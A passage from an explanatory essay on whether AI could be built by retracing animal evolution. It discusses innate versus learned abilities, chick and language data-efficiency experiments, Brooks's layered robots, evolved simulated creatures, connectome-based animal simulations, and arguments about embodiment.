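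The box-opening bees suggest that humans are not the only animals that can copy something they could not invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found something similar in chimpanzees. None of 66 chimpanzees worked out in three months how to get peanuts from a machine, but 14 learned after the researchers had trained others to show them. Neither experiment involved a ratchet, however, because humans had designed both solutions, and no bee or chimpanzee improved on them and passed the improvement on.

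Culture may also affect how brains evolve. If animals often learn from each other, selection may favour better learning in general. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo-living orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, and the Bornean species. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and restraining their impulses, as this theory predicts. But with only two species, any other difference between them could be the cause.

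Culture cannot be the whole explanation. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. After nine months, she responded to many spoken phrases but had not said a word. Living in a human culture is not enough for an animal that cannot absorb most of it. Herrmann and colleagues think the human ability to absorb culture grew out of older primate skills for understanding what others see and want. That is plausible, but it does not show whether a machine would need those skills before it could learn from human culture.

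## What newborn animals inherit and what they learn

Experiments on adult animals usually cannot show which abilities an animal inherited and which it learned. The difference matters for AI because most artificial neural networks start with random weights. If animals learn nearly everything after birth, a good learning method and enough experience might be all a machine needs, but if they inherit many of their abilities, engineers need another way to provide what evolution gave animals.

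### Abilities present at birth

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring shaped by evolution, not from clever learning. Zador, a neuroscientist who later led the paper that revived Moravec's argument, starts from how little time animals have to learn. One system that answered questions about pictures learned from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night, for a year to collect as many. Most animals have even less time. A spider hunts from birth, and a colt walks within hours.

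Fostering experiments give the clearest evidence that animals inherit some behaviors. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they cannot have copied the design from her.

Inherited and learned abilities also work together. The first time rat pups explore outside the nest, they already have brain cells that respond to particular places, so the tendency to map space seems innate, but a pup still has to learn each new map. The evidence on faces is mixed. Zador cites evidence that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred them at first sight, but Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) found that monkeys raised this way looked more at hands and did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. Those patches seem to need some experience of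 faces to develop.

Zador explains the mixture of inherited and learned behavior by natural selection. If two species perform equally well as adults, but one is at 98% of that level at birth and the other is at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is useful when surroundings change too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but not the location of this year's fruit.

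### Why the genome cannot list the connections

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each nucleotide carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador assumes that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take

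10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador's figure of at least a millionfold is slightly too high on these numbers. But the calculation underestimates the ratio, because it leaves out the strength of each connection and assumes the whole genome is available to specify the brain, although the rest of the body needs instructions too.

A genome can be large enough to list every connection in a very small nervous system. According to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a table of every possible connection between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 9 × 10⁴ bits, and its genome can hold 2 × 10⁸, about two thousand times as much. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. One rule, such as "connect each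 neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size.

The calculation limits how detailed inherited wiring can be, but it does not show how much behaviour the wiring produces. A genome that specified only a general learning method would fit in the same space, so Zador's case also depends on the evidence from colts and deer mice. He suggests that the limit may be useful, because compact rules are more likely to work in new situations than a detailed record of old ones. In support, he notes that evolution could have made our genome larger, since a lungfish's is more than 40 times the size. This is weak support, because most of the extra DNA is repeated sequences, which add few instructions.

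Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether compact rules can encode a skill. They gave every artificial neuron a binary label and trained a small "genome" network to predict the connection strength between any two neurons from their labels. The small network then set the starting weights of a much larger one. They trained the large network on its task, refitted the small one to the resulting weights, and repeated the cycle. Chance accuracy is 10% in both tasks below.

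| Task | Compression | Correct before practice | Correct after full training, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The "inherited" weights gave the photograph network a head start, but it then learned no faster than a network that started with random weights and had reached the same score. Rules from the digit task even slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothing. Compression helped more with a simulated running cheetah. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding along upside down, while networks grown from compressed rules ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that recurrent networks also performed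 equally well with far more compressible wiring.

A compact code can therefore hold a skill, at least in small networks. The greatest compression that kept nearly full performance was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, far short of 600,000-fold. The method also writes what a network learned during its life back into its genome. Natural selection cannot do this, so the experiment does not show how hard such rules are to evolve.

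### Chicks that have seen one object

Chicks are good subjects for separating what animals inherit from what they learn. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that they can walk on their first day and need no parent, so researchers can control everything they see. In a 2013 experiment by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers where the only objects were images on two display walls. For a week, each chick saw one virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on what they see early in life, becoming attached to it and staying close.

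In the second week, the familiar object appeared on one wall and a new object on the other. The familiar object was shown from 12 ranges of view, 11 of which the chick had never seen. According to *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), the new object had the same size and colour as the familiar one and appeared from the angle the chick already knew. Chicks spent more time beside the familiar object in 79% of trials with the old view and 69% of trials with new views, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Turning one of these objects can change the image more than replacing it with the other, so a chick that only matched images would often have chosen wrongly.

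The chicks needed very little variety, but they still had plenty of experience. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) calculate in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that a newborn takes in 36,000 images an hour if its brain learns from ten images a second.

They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around it at random, and trained each network on 10,000 of the resulting images without labels. They used convolutional networks, whose wiring builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. To score each network, they froze it, trained a simple classifier on top to tell the two objects apart, and tested the classifier on other views. All the networks did at least as well as the chicks when the classifier was trained on 10 of the 12 views. With only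 one or two views, networks trained with the best methods still performed comparably to the chicks.

Convolutional wiring could have played the part of inheritance here. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, therefore used transformers, the kind of network behind LLMs, which do not start with these assumptions about images. Each network turned image t into a list of numbers zₜ and learned by reducing

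Lₜ = −log { [exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σₖ≠ₜ exp(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) }

Here sim measures how alike two lists are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss falls when images less than a third of a second apart get similar lists and other images get different ones. Since one object seldom replaces another in that time, the network learns to treat successive views of the same object as alike. After training on 80,000 images, networks of every size matched or beat the chicks when the classifier was trained on 11 of the 12 views, though the smallest network did worse than the others.

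These results show that the chamber provided enough information to learn from, which is good evidence against the claim that networks always need millions of varied pictures. They don't show that the networks did everything the chicks did. The classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, often from most of the angles, while the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the tests. The networks also didn't decide where to go or what to look at.

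*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* tested artificial agents that moved around a virtual chamber and learned from rewards they generated themselves, such as a reward for novelty. Much like imprinted chicks, the agents came to prefer the familiar object, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, whereas almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones.

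### Learning before birth

An animal can also start learning before it sees anything. During development, waves of activity spread across the retina without any light. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves with settings based on chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of them.

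The networks developed three features of newborn visual systems. Early layers became sensitive to the angle of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Untrained networks and networks that received the same images in scrambled order had none of these features.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. This goes too far, since genes build the retina that produces the retinal waves, and the researchers themselves chose a learning method that suits smooth motion. The finding fits Zador's account better than it first appears to, because a genome too small to list connections could still specify a simple pattern of activity that trains them. But organising the visual system does not by itself produce a behaviour, and retinal waves could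 hardly explain how a deer mouse knows what kind of burrow to dig.

### How much language a child needs

Machines seem to need the most extra data to learn language. Recordings of American families suggest that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word.

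| Learner | Approximate words | Compared with the most talked-to 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age 5 | 10–35 million | 0.1–0.4 times |
| Child by age 13 | 26–91 million | 0.3–1 times |
| Llama 3 | 11 trillion | 120,000 times |
| Qwen3 | 27 trillion | 300,000 times |

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from 10 or 100 million words. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers reported that the best entries in the first year outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests included choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". But the winning models went through their text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes in 2025.

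Many teams in the first competition gave their models easy text before hard text, as a parent might, but most gained little. In 2024, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models. A better sequence, or richer experience than captioned pictures, might still help.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on data closer to a child's actual experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years, paired with what people said. Given one of 22 words, the network picked the matching picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network can therefore learn some links between words and things from ordinary scenes, though a two-year-old does much more with a word than match it to a picture.

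The remaining gap is mostly in knowledge. Yian Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that models learn most features of grammar from 10 to 100 million words but need billions to acquire much common-sense knowledge. A child gets some of that knowledge by seeing and doing things, while an LLM must get all of it from text. An LLM also learns far more facts than any child. Because of both differences, the ratio of 120,000 does not measure how much worse an LLM's learning method is.

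### An evolutionary loop around a developmental one

Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture that would reproduce both inheritance and learning. Its first component, System A, learns by observation. It hides part of its input, for example the next moment of a video, and adjusts its weights θ to predict the hidden part x_target from the visible part x_input:

θ* = arg min_θ E[ℒ(f_θ(x_input), x_target)]

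System B learns by acting, using the reinforcement learning described earlier. System A could help B avoid many failed attempts by predicting what an action will lead to, and B could turn an object over to give A a view of the object's hidden side.

System M, the controller, determines which of A and B learns and from what. It opens and closes the connections between the other parts in response to simple signals, such as surprise, pain or the presence of a face, but does not process images or movements itself. During sleep, for instance, it would shut off the senses and muscles and let A and B learn from replayed memories. In an LLM, engineers do this job by running pretraining before reinforcement learning.

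The three systems depend on one another, so none can easily start first. B needs A's picture of the world, A needs the data that B collects, and M needs signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would solve this with two loops. The inner loop is a single life:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env), for i = 0, …, K − 1

The symbol φ stands for the machine's genome, which sets the starting state of all three systems. A and B then change through K steps of experience in the environment Env, while M stays fixed. The outer loop is evolution, which searches for the genome that gives the best lives:

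φ* = arg min_φ ℒ(A₀, …, A_K; B₀, …, B_K)

In this second formula, ℒ penalizes poor performance over the machine's whole life, so a genome can lower it through better abilities at birth or faster learning. People would design only the penalty and the environments.

The method takes a lot of computation because a whole life counts as one data point for the outer loop. A million lives with a million learning steps each would take 10¹² steps. If every life lasted an hour, running them one after another would take 114 years, so it needs very fast simulators and many machines running in parallel.

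Researchers have tested parts of this design. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned a predictive model of several games and used it to plan at a superhuman level. This combines Systems A and B in a narrow setting. Rewards for curiosity have helped other programs explore video games. Two-loop methods also exist, mostly for fairly simple problems. Nobody has built System M as proposed or evolved all three systems together. The proposal describes itself as a blueprint and says that broad, fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

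They suggest making the environments gradually more varied and less predictable over the generations, without asking engineers to build a fish and then a mouse. This would set the order of the environments but leave open which abilities appear first.

### Other sources of starting structure

Designing the structure by hand avoids the computation that the outer loop requires. Convolutional networks are the best example, since their design drew on studies of the visual cortex and gave them a useful bias before any training. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) want to borrow more from biology, specifically from how organisms develop. They present two learning systems built on such principles, and hope this approach will give networks a clearer internal organisation and stop new learning from destroying old knowledge. But hand-made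 structure may matter less when data are plentiful. In the chick experiments, transformers learned from 80,000 images what was partly built into convolutional networks.

Zador thinks that only a machine structured like a brain can match human abilities, because what people call general intelligence is a specialised human set of skills. He compares AI to an aeroplane, which flies faster than a bird but cannot dive into water for a fish. The comparison shows that a different design can lack some abilities, but not that it must lack the important ones. In 2019, Zador could say that artificial networks were far worse at language than a four-year-old. LLMs have since overtaken four-year-olds on most language tests, though they don't much resemble a cortex. His other examples, building a nest and loading a dishwasher, depend more on physical skill.

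Pretraining is the third possible source, and it has no genomic bottleneck. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, about 20 times the capacity of the human genome. Developers can copy all of it into the next system, passing on learned knowledge directly, which animals cannot do through their genes. But this helps only with knowledge that the training data contain. Text contains a great deal about arithmetic but very little about how a colt shifts its weight when it first stands up, so a machine that needed the colt's abilities would have to get them from video, simulation or a body of its own.

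## Attempts to build upward from simple creatures

Since the mid-1980s, engineers have tried several ways of building artificial creatures from the bottom up. Some wired simple robots by hand and added abilities one at a time. Others used simulated evolution to design the bodies, or copied a particular animal as closely as they could. These projects come closer than any others to trying the stepwise route through animal intelligence.

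### One robot, three layers

Gat recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The robot began each cycle by building a model of its surroundings. Brooks writes in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991) that one cycle could take one to five minutes or more, by which time moving objects had changed position. In his alternative, the subsumption architecture, all the layers run at once, and each connects sensors to motors.

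Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, explains the design on a robot later known as Allen, which was 43 centimetres wide and had a ring of twelve sonars. The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats each obstacle as a source of a push that weakens with the square of the distance. If obstacle i is at distance dᵢ in direction uᵢ, the total push is

F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

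When F was strong enough, Allen turned and moved in the direction of F. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With only this layer, Allen stayed in an open space until someone approached, then moved away. Two people could herd it through a doorway.

The next layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so, it picks a random heading and adds a pull in that direction to F. Suppose a box half a metre ahead pushes the robot back with 4 units of force, and a wall one metre to the left pushes it right with 1 unit. If the pull is 5 units forward, the sum is 1 unit forward and 1 to the right, so the robot moves diagonally around the box.

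The wandering layer takes control by suppression. It sends its result along a wire that feeds into the one running from the avoiding layer to the motors. A message arriving there blocks the lower layer's messages for a short time and takes their place. In later robots the block lasted only 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it failed, the lower layer took over again. The stopping reflex kept working throughout, and nobody had to change the avoiding layer to add the wandering layer.

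A third layer explores by picking a distant place that looks reachable and replacing the random heading with one towards it. Obstacles may push the robot off course, so this layer tracks the turning of the wheels and corrects the heading. Sometimes faulty sonar readings led it to pick a place behind a wall. The pull towards the place and the push from the wall then cancelled out, and Allen stopped. A module that responds whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds then started a new search, which got Allen moving again even though no part of it could identify why it had stopped.

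Brooks listed eight levels of competence to build in this way:

1. avoiding objects;
2. wandering;
3. exploring;
4. mapping the surroundings and planning routes;
5. noticing changes;
6. reasoning about identifiable objects;
7. planning changes to the world;
8. reasoning about how objects behave.

By 1986 he had built the lowest two and part of the third, with sonar standing in for an unfinished vision module.

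### From insects to Cog

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the robots that followed. One of them, Genghis, weighed a kilogram and walked on six legs. Successive layers let it stand, walk without sensing anything, adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and follow a person by body heat. It had no central model of its body, or even of a single leg. The builders added each ability without altering the working network below it, so layering worked as Brooks had said it would, at least for walking.

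The robot Herbert collected empty drink cans from office desks. Its behaviours sent no messages to one another. A laser system lined the robot up with a can, the arm began to move once the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the arm pulled back just as it did when it found the can itself. This helped Herbert take advantage of lucky accidents, but its hand could not distinguish a can from another object of similar size.

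Toto, the robot that planned routes with a map of landmarks, reached the fourth level on the 1986 list. Herbert met part of the sixth level by handling one kind of object, cans, but it could not reason about them. None of these robots came near the top two levels.

Brooks called layering a "simplistic and crude analogy to evolutionary development". Unlike layering, evolution also rebuilds the old layers. In people, for example, the cortex connects directly to some of the motor neurons that move the fingers, a connection that rats lack. Engineers who never alter a working layer cannot make such improvements.

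Cog, the humanoid that Brooks's laboratory began building in 1993, had a head, arms and a torso fixed to a stand. Over the next ten years the researchers got it to look at moving things, reach for what it saw, turn a crank, copy a nod and prod objects to find where one ended and the next began. Most of these were separate demonstrations, and nobody combined them into anything like the abilities of a small child. The project ended in about 2003. The most successful descendant of the approach was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002. It wandered around a room and turned away from obstacles, much as Allen had done with two layers.

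### Why the line stopped

One explanation is that hand-built layers become unmanageable. In 1990 Brooks listed four unsolved problems: getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, combining information from several senses, automating the connections between behaviours, and automating the construction of new ones. The number of pairs of behaviours that might interfere grows quickly, from 3 pairs among three behaviours to 66 among twelve and 4,950 among a hundred. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried the architecture in 1991, found that because higher layers act on the internal workings of lower ones, a small change to a low layer could require redesigning everything above it. Many robot builders kept the fast reactive layer but put a conventional planner back on top.

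Others think the robots lacked concepts, as Kirsh had argued. In course notes on Brooks, Rapaport (2003) objects that memory, reasoning and learning by being told all require concepts, and therefore representations. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted in Jordanous (2020), expected internal models to become more important as tasks became more "representation-hungry", meaning more concerned with distant, abstract or non-existent things. The robots got as far as maps and stopped before reasoning, which fits this explanation. But reasoning was also last on Brooks's list, so any difficulty that grew with complexity would have stopped them at about the same place.

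A third possibility is that the robots learned too little. People had to invent and wire nearly every behaviour, and nobody knows how to write down everything a two-year-old can do. Later work supports this explanation the most, because learning has since produced movements far more complex than any that people wired by hand. If it is right, the failure counts less against the stepwise route, because a bottom-up system could learn its layers.

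Brooks considered deeper causes in a 2001 *Nature* essay. The models might have a few parameters wrong, be too simple, or need more computing power, or biologists might be missing something fundamental about living matter. The last possibility is hard to test until someone says what is missing.

Using physical robots also slowed the work. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied to Brooks that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents. He proposed building agents that act in operating systems and databases, where experiments take less money, effort and expertise. This would have allowed many more experiments, but they would not have tested whether intelligence can grow from animal skills, because an agent that moves files never has to keep its balance or find its way home. Simulated bodies are a compromise, since they can pose these physical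 problems without requiring a robot.

### Bodies that evolve

Karl Sims (1994) used simulated evolution to design creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature's genome described its body and the small network that controlled it. In a typical run, the program tested 300 creatures, kept the best fifth, and filled the next generation with altered and recombined copies of them. It repeated this for up to 100 generations. When Sims selected for speed in water, some creatures paddled with flippers and others wriggled like snakes, though he had designed neither movement. In another experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and some evolved ways to hold off their opponents.

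Selection also favored creatures that scored well without doing the intended task. A tall creature could score well at "walking" by falling over, so Sims let every creature collapse to a stable position before he started measuring. Each lineage became good only at the task that Sims scored. Researchers have since evolved many more creatures, but no known run has kept producing new kinds of ability, as animal evolution did.

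Agrim Gupta and colleagues (2021) combined evolution with learning. Each simulated body started with an untrained network and had 5 million steps to learn to move by reinforcement learning. The best learner in each group of four then produced an offspring that inherited its body, slightly altered, but none of its learning. Each run covered about 4,000 bodies and ten generations on flat ground, rough ground, or rough ground where the creature also had to push a box to a target.

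Evolved bodies sped up learning. After ten generations, creatures needed about half as much training to reach a given standard, even though the researchers had selected for final performance, not speed. The better bodies were more stable and used less energy, which makes control easier to learn. This is a case of the Baldwin effect, in which descendants acquire early in life what their ancestors learned late. Bodies from the harder environments also did better at new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball.

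However, the method takes 4,000 lifetimes of training to save each later learner half a lifetime, so about 8,000 learners would have to use the evolved body before it reduced total computation. The tasks were also limited to moving and pushing, so the experiment shows that a good body makes bodily skills easier to learn, but not whether it helps with anything else.

Evolving real bodies is much harder. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) proposes machines whose bodies and software would change together, each guiding the other. It says no existing system fully does this. Current machines can rearrange modules or switch functions, but fundamentally new hardware may take a long time to design, make and check.

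### Copying a worm, a fly and a rat

With only 302 neurons, the worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to copy, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram in 1986. But the diagram does not show how strong each connection is, or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also omits chemical signals that pass between neurons with no direct connection. When Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time and recorded the others, the responses often differed from what one would expect from the wiring.

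OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project, has been working on a complete digital worm since 2011. Mengdi Zhao and colleagues (2024) modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and linked the network to a simulated body. The model worm zigzagged towards food much as a real one does. Real worms also learn which bacteria make them ill, find mates and lay eggs, and no model yet reproduces all of these behaviours.

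Engineers have had more success borrowing ideas from the worm than copying it. Mathias Lechner and colleagues (2020) used a network of 19 artificial neurons, with a layout inspired by the worm's nervous system, to keep a car in its lane. A conventional network processed the camera images first. This result gives some support to the weak version of the stepwise claim, but the system used only one idea from the worm and reproduced almost none of its behaviour.

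In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to build a simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts fired too. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check against experiments were right. The simulation worked without learning, which is good evidence for Zador's view that inherited wiring can encode behaviour. However, it had no body, and no hunger to vary its response to sugar.

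Sarah Pugliese and colleagues (2025) simulated the fly's nerve cord, which has a role similar to that of our spinal cord. A steady signal from the brain was enough to produce a walking rhythm, which they traced to a core circuit of three neurons.

Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) started from the body instead. They built a detailed physical model of a fly and used reinforcement learning to train ordinary artificial networks, without the fly's wiring, to make it walk and fly along paths recorded from real flies. Other researchers have begun to combine wiring and body. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly from the Swiss university EPFL, has followed another simulated fly using a visual system based partly on that of a real fly.

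There is no full wiring diagram of the rat brain to copy. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) recorded the movements of freely moving rats and the activity of neurons in two brain areas that control movement. They then trained a network to make a simulated rat body repeat the movements. At each moment, the network received the next short stretch of the real rat's movement and the current state of the simulated body, and computed the forces to apply. It could also reproduce movements not in its training data. Its internal activity predicted the real neurons' activity better than any measurement of the movement did, so the network is useful for studying brains.

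The virtual rat is less impressive as a test of the stepwise route, because all its decisions come from the recording. The network computes how to rear up or turn, but a real rat has already decided when and why. Flexible behaviour means reaching a goal when the usual way no longer works, such as when someone blocks the path to food. An earlier virtual rat, by Josh Merel and colleagues (2020), came somewhat closer to this. Using simulated vision and rewards, one network learned four tasks, including jumping over gaps and searching a maze. But it had practised all four, and nobody showed that it could work out a new task for itself.

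### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 to measure this kind of progress. A robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The tests would start with worms and flies, then move through fish and rodents to primates, and researchers would compare each machine's behaviour with a record of the real species' behaviour. Feng and colleagues credit Turing with proposing this test in 1950, but the test he proposed used only typed conversation.

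The test needs a more exact definition of "indistinguishable" before anyone can pass it. Suppose judges see 100 pairs of clips, each showing a real rat and a virtual one, and try to pick the real rat. Judges who could not tell them apart would usually get between 40 and 60 right. The virtual rat could produce that result by replaying a recording, as long as nothing unexpected happened. A useful test would therefore have to change the surroundings and run long enough for hunger, fear and memory to affect the animal's behavior.

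Even then, the test would not measure energy efficiency, which is one of the proposal's goals, because judges who saw only a virtual squirrel's behaviour could not tell how much energy it used. According to the proposal, training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The same energy could run the brain for about 5,700 years.

In other ways the test demands too much. A machine could find food, avoid danger and remember places as well as a rat does, but fail because it did the steps of washing its face in the wrong order. The middle version of the stepwise claim requires animal abilities, not the habits of one species. A machine that failed the test like this might still have everything that later stages need.

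In 2023 Zador and colleagues said that no system was close to passing the test. Since then, the virtual fly and rat have come to move much more like real animals, but no group appears to have passed the test for a whole animal, even the worm.

### Principles older than brains

Pezzulo and Levin would start further back, with abilities that living things had before they had nervous systems. They take intelligence to be the ability to reach a goal by different means. In one of their examples, researchers grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail. The eye's nerve reached the spinal cord and not the brain, but the tadpole could still use the eye to learn from what it saw, even though none of its ancestors had had such a body.

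An agent's "cognitive light cone" is their term for how far its goals extend in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it at that moment, while a person can buy sugar for tomorrow's cake or work to keep food prices stable over the coming century. By this standard, Brooks's robots did make some progress. With one layer, Allen responded only to what was near it, whereas Toto could head for a landmark on the other side of an office. But the cone is not yet an exact measure, because nobody has said how to weigh distance against time or against the complexity of a goal.

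Pezzulo and Levin think five design principles allowed such cones to grow. Engineers have tried something like each of them:

| Principle | Closest attempts in machines | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy from the start | Programs that choose their own training examples or play against themselves | Goals that come from having to keep oneself going |
| Growth from parts that are themselves active | Modular robots that assemble themselves | Machines that make their own parts |
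| Continuous rebuilding | Learning that continues during use | Machines that revise their own design and aims |
| Use of physical constraints | Robots whose legs swing like pendulums; energy-saving chips | Wide use in mainstream AI |
| Signals that let the whole guide its parts | Simulated cells that grow into a pattern | Goals that change with circumstances |

In 2014 more than a thousand coin-sized robots at Harvard arranged themselves into shapes such as a star, though people had built the robots and given them the shapes. A six-legged robot built by Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) found a new way to walk within two minutes of leg damage by searching thousands of gaits that a computer had worked out beforehand. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, including Levin, trained simulated cells to grow into a picture of a lizard and regrow missing pieces, though each cell received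 signals only from its neighbours. Each of these machines shows a narrow form of one or two of the five principles, and no machine combines all five in anything like the way an animal does.

The principles could be useful without being necessary. Pezzulo and Levin say that autonomy comes before everything else in organisms, "but not necessarily in artificial systems". They accept that future AI may not need to work under the same constraints as life. Their evidence is mainly biological, and they report no machine that did better because it followed all five principles. Levin's laboratory has a research agreement with a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.

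Their account also makes it harder to say where a stepwise programme should begin. If flexible problem-solving started in single cells, Brooks skipped most of its history by starting with insect-like robots. Anyone who blames the failure of those robots on a missing earlier stage could always name a still earlier one.

### What the slow progress shows

Four decades of this work have not produced a machine with the full abilities of a mouse. The approach may be a poor one, but Moravec would also have predicted slow progress, since he thought animal abilities were the hard part.

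The projects were also small. If an evolutionary experiment like Gupta's used a thousand processors for a whole day, each doing 10¹¹ operations a second, it would perform about 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-millionth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Fellous and colleagues say that many of the efforts they want are too large for one laboratory, and suggest learning from the particle physics centre CERN and the Webb space telescope.

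With so little spending, failure is weak evidence against the stepwise route. Suppose the route is equally likely to be good or bad, and that on these budgets, failure to reach human level by now was 90% likely if the route is good and certain if it is bad. The failure then lowers the probability that the route is good only from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

Lack of money and computing power only partly explains what held the worm models back. Any laptop can run a simple simulation of 302 neurons, and biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but they haven't known enough about how its neurons affect one another. More money could pay to measure those effects, but the case shows that copying even a very simple animal is difficult when nobody knows which details matter. An engineer who wants a machine that finds food may do better to train one from scratch.

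No one has followed evolution's order for long, either. Brooks's group jumped from insect-like robots to a humanoid. The worm, fly and rat models come from different groups, each of which started from scratch, so the virtual rat contains nothing that the virtual fly learned. These projects therefore hardly test the strong version of the stepwise claim.

A fairer trial would give two machines the same total computing. One would spend all of it learning a mouse's abilities. The other would learn a worm's abilities, then a fish's, then a mouse's, keeping what it had learned at each stage. If the second machine ended up with better mouse abilities, the evolutionary order would have been worth following. Gupta's experiment partly followed this design, since bodies from harder environments did better at new tasks, but each new creature inherited only a body and had to learn everything else again.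 Robots trained on large datasets do keep what they have learned from one task to the next, but their builders choose the tasks for their usefulness, not for their place in evolution.

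## Whether thought needs a body

Brooks built robots partly because he thought that intelligence depends on contact with the world. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for similar conclusions. If they are right, the middle version of the stepwise claim gains support, since sensing and moving are most of what simpler animals do. But the claim that thought needs a body can mean three different things:

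- the acquisition claim: a thinker needs a body to form concepts;
- the use claim: a thinker needs a body to go on using concepts it already has;
- the meaning claim: without a body, a system's words and symbols are not about anything, however well it performs.

Someone who lost all sensation and movement as an adult and went on thinking would refute the use claim. Hawking is only a partial counterexample, because he lost most of his movement but kept his senses. Even a total loss would not refute the acquisition claim, because the person would already have formed their concepts. A machine that learned only from text and could do all human cognitive work would refute it. A defender of the meaning claim could still say that the machine manipulated symbols without understanding them.

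### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers of the time assumed that intelligent behaviour comes from applying rules to facts. Dreyfus thought people mostly rely on skills they cannot put into words, and later called this skilled coping. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but the rule fails on a steep hill or with a heavy load. The instructor can add exceptions, but the learner then needs further rules for recognising when an exception applies. An experienced driver responds to the situation without relying on rules. Dreyfus held that people acquire such skills through their bodies, and that bodily needs make some things in a situation matter more than others.

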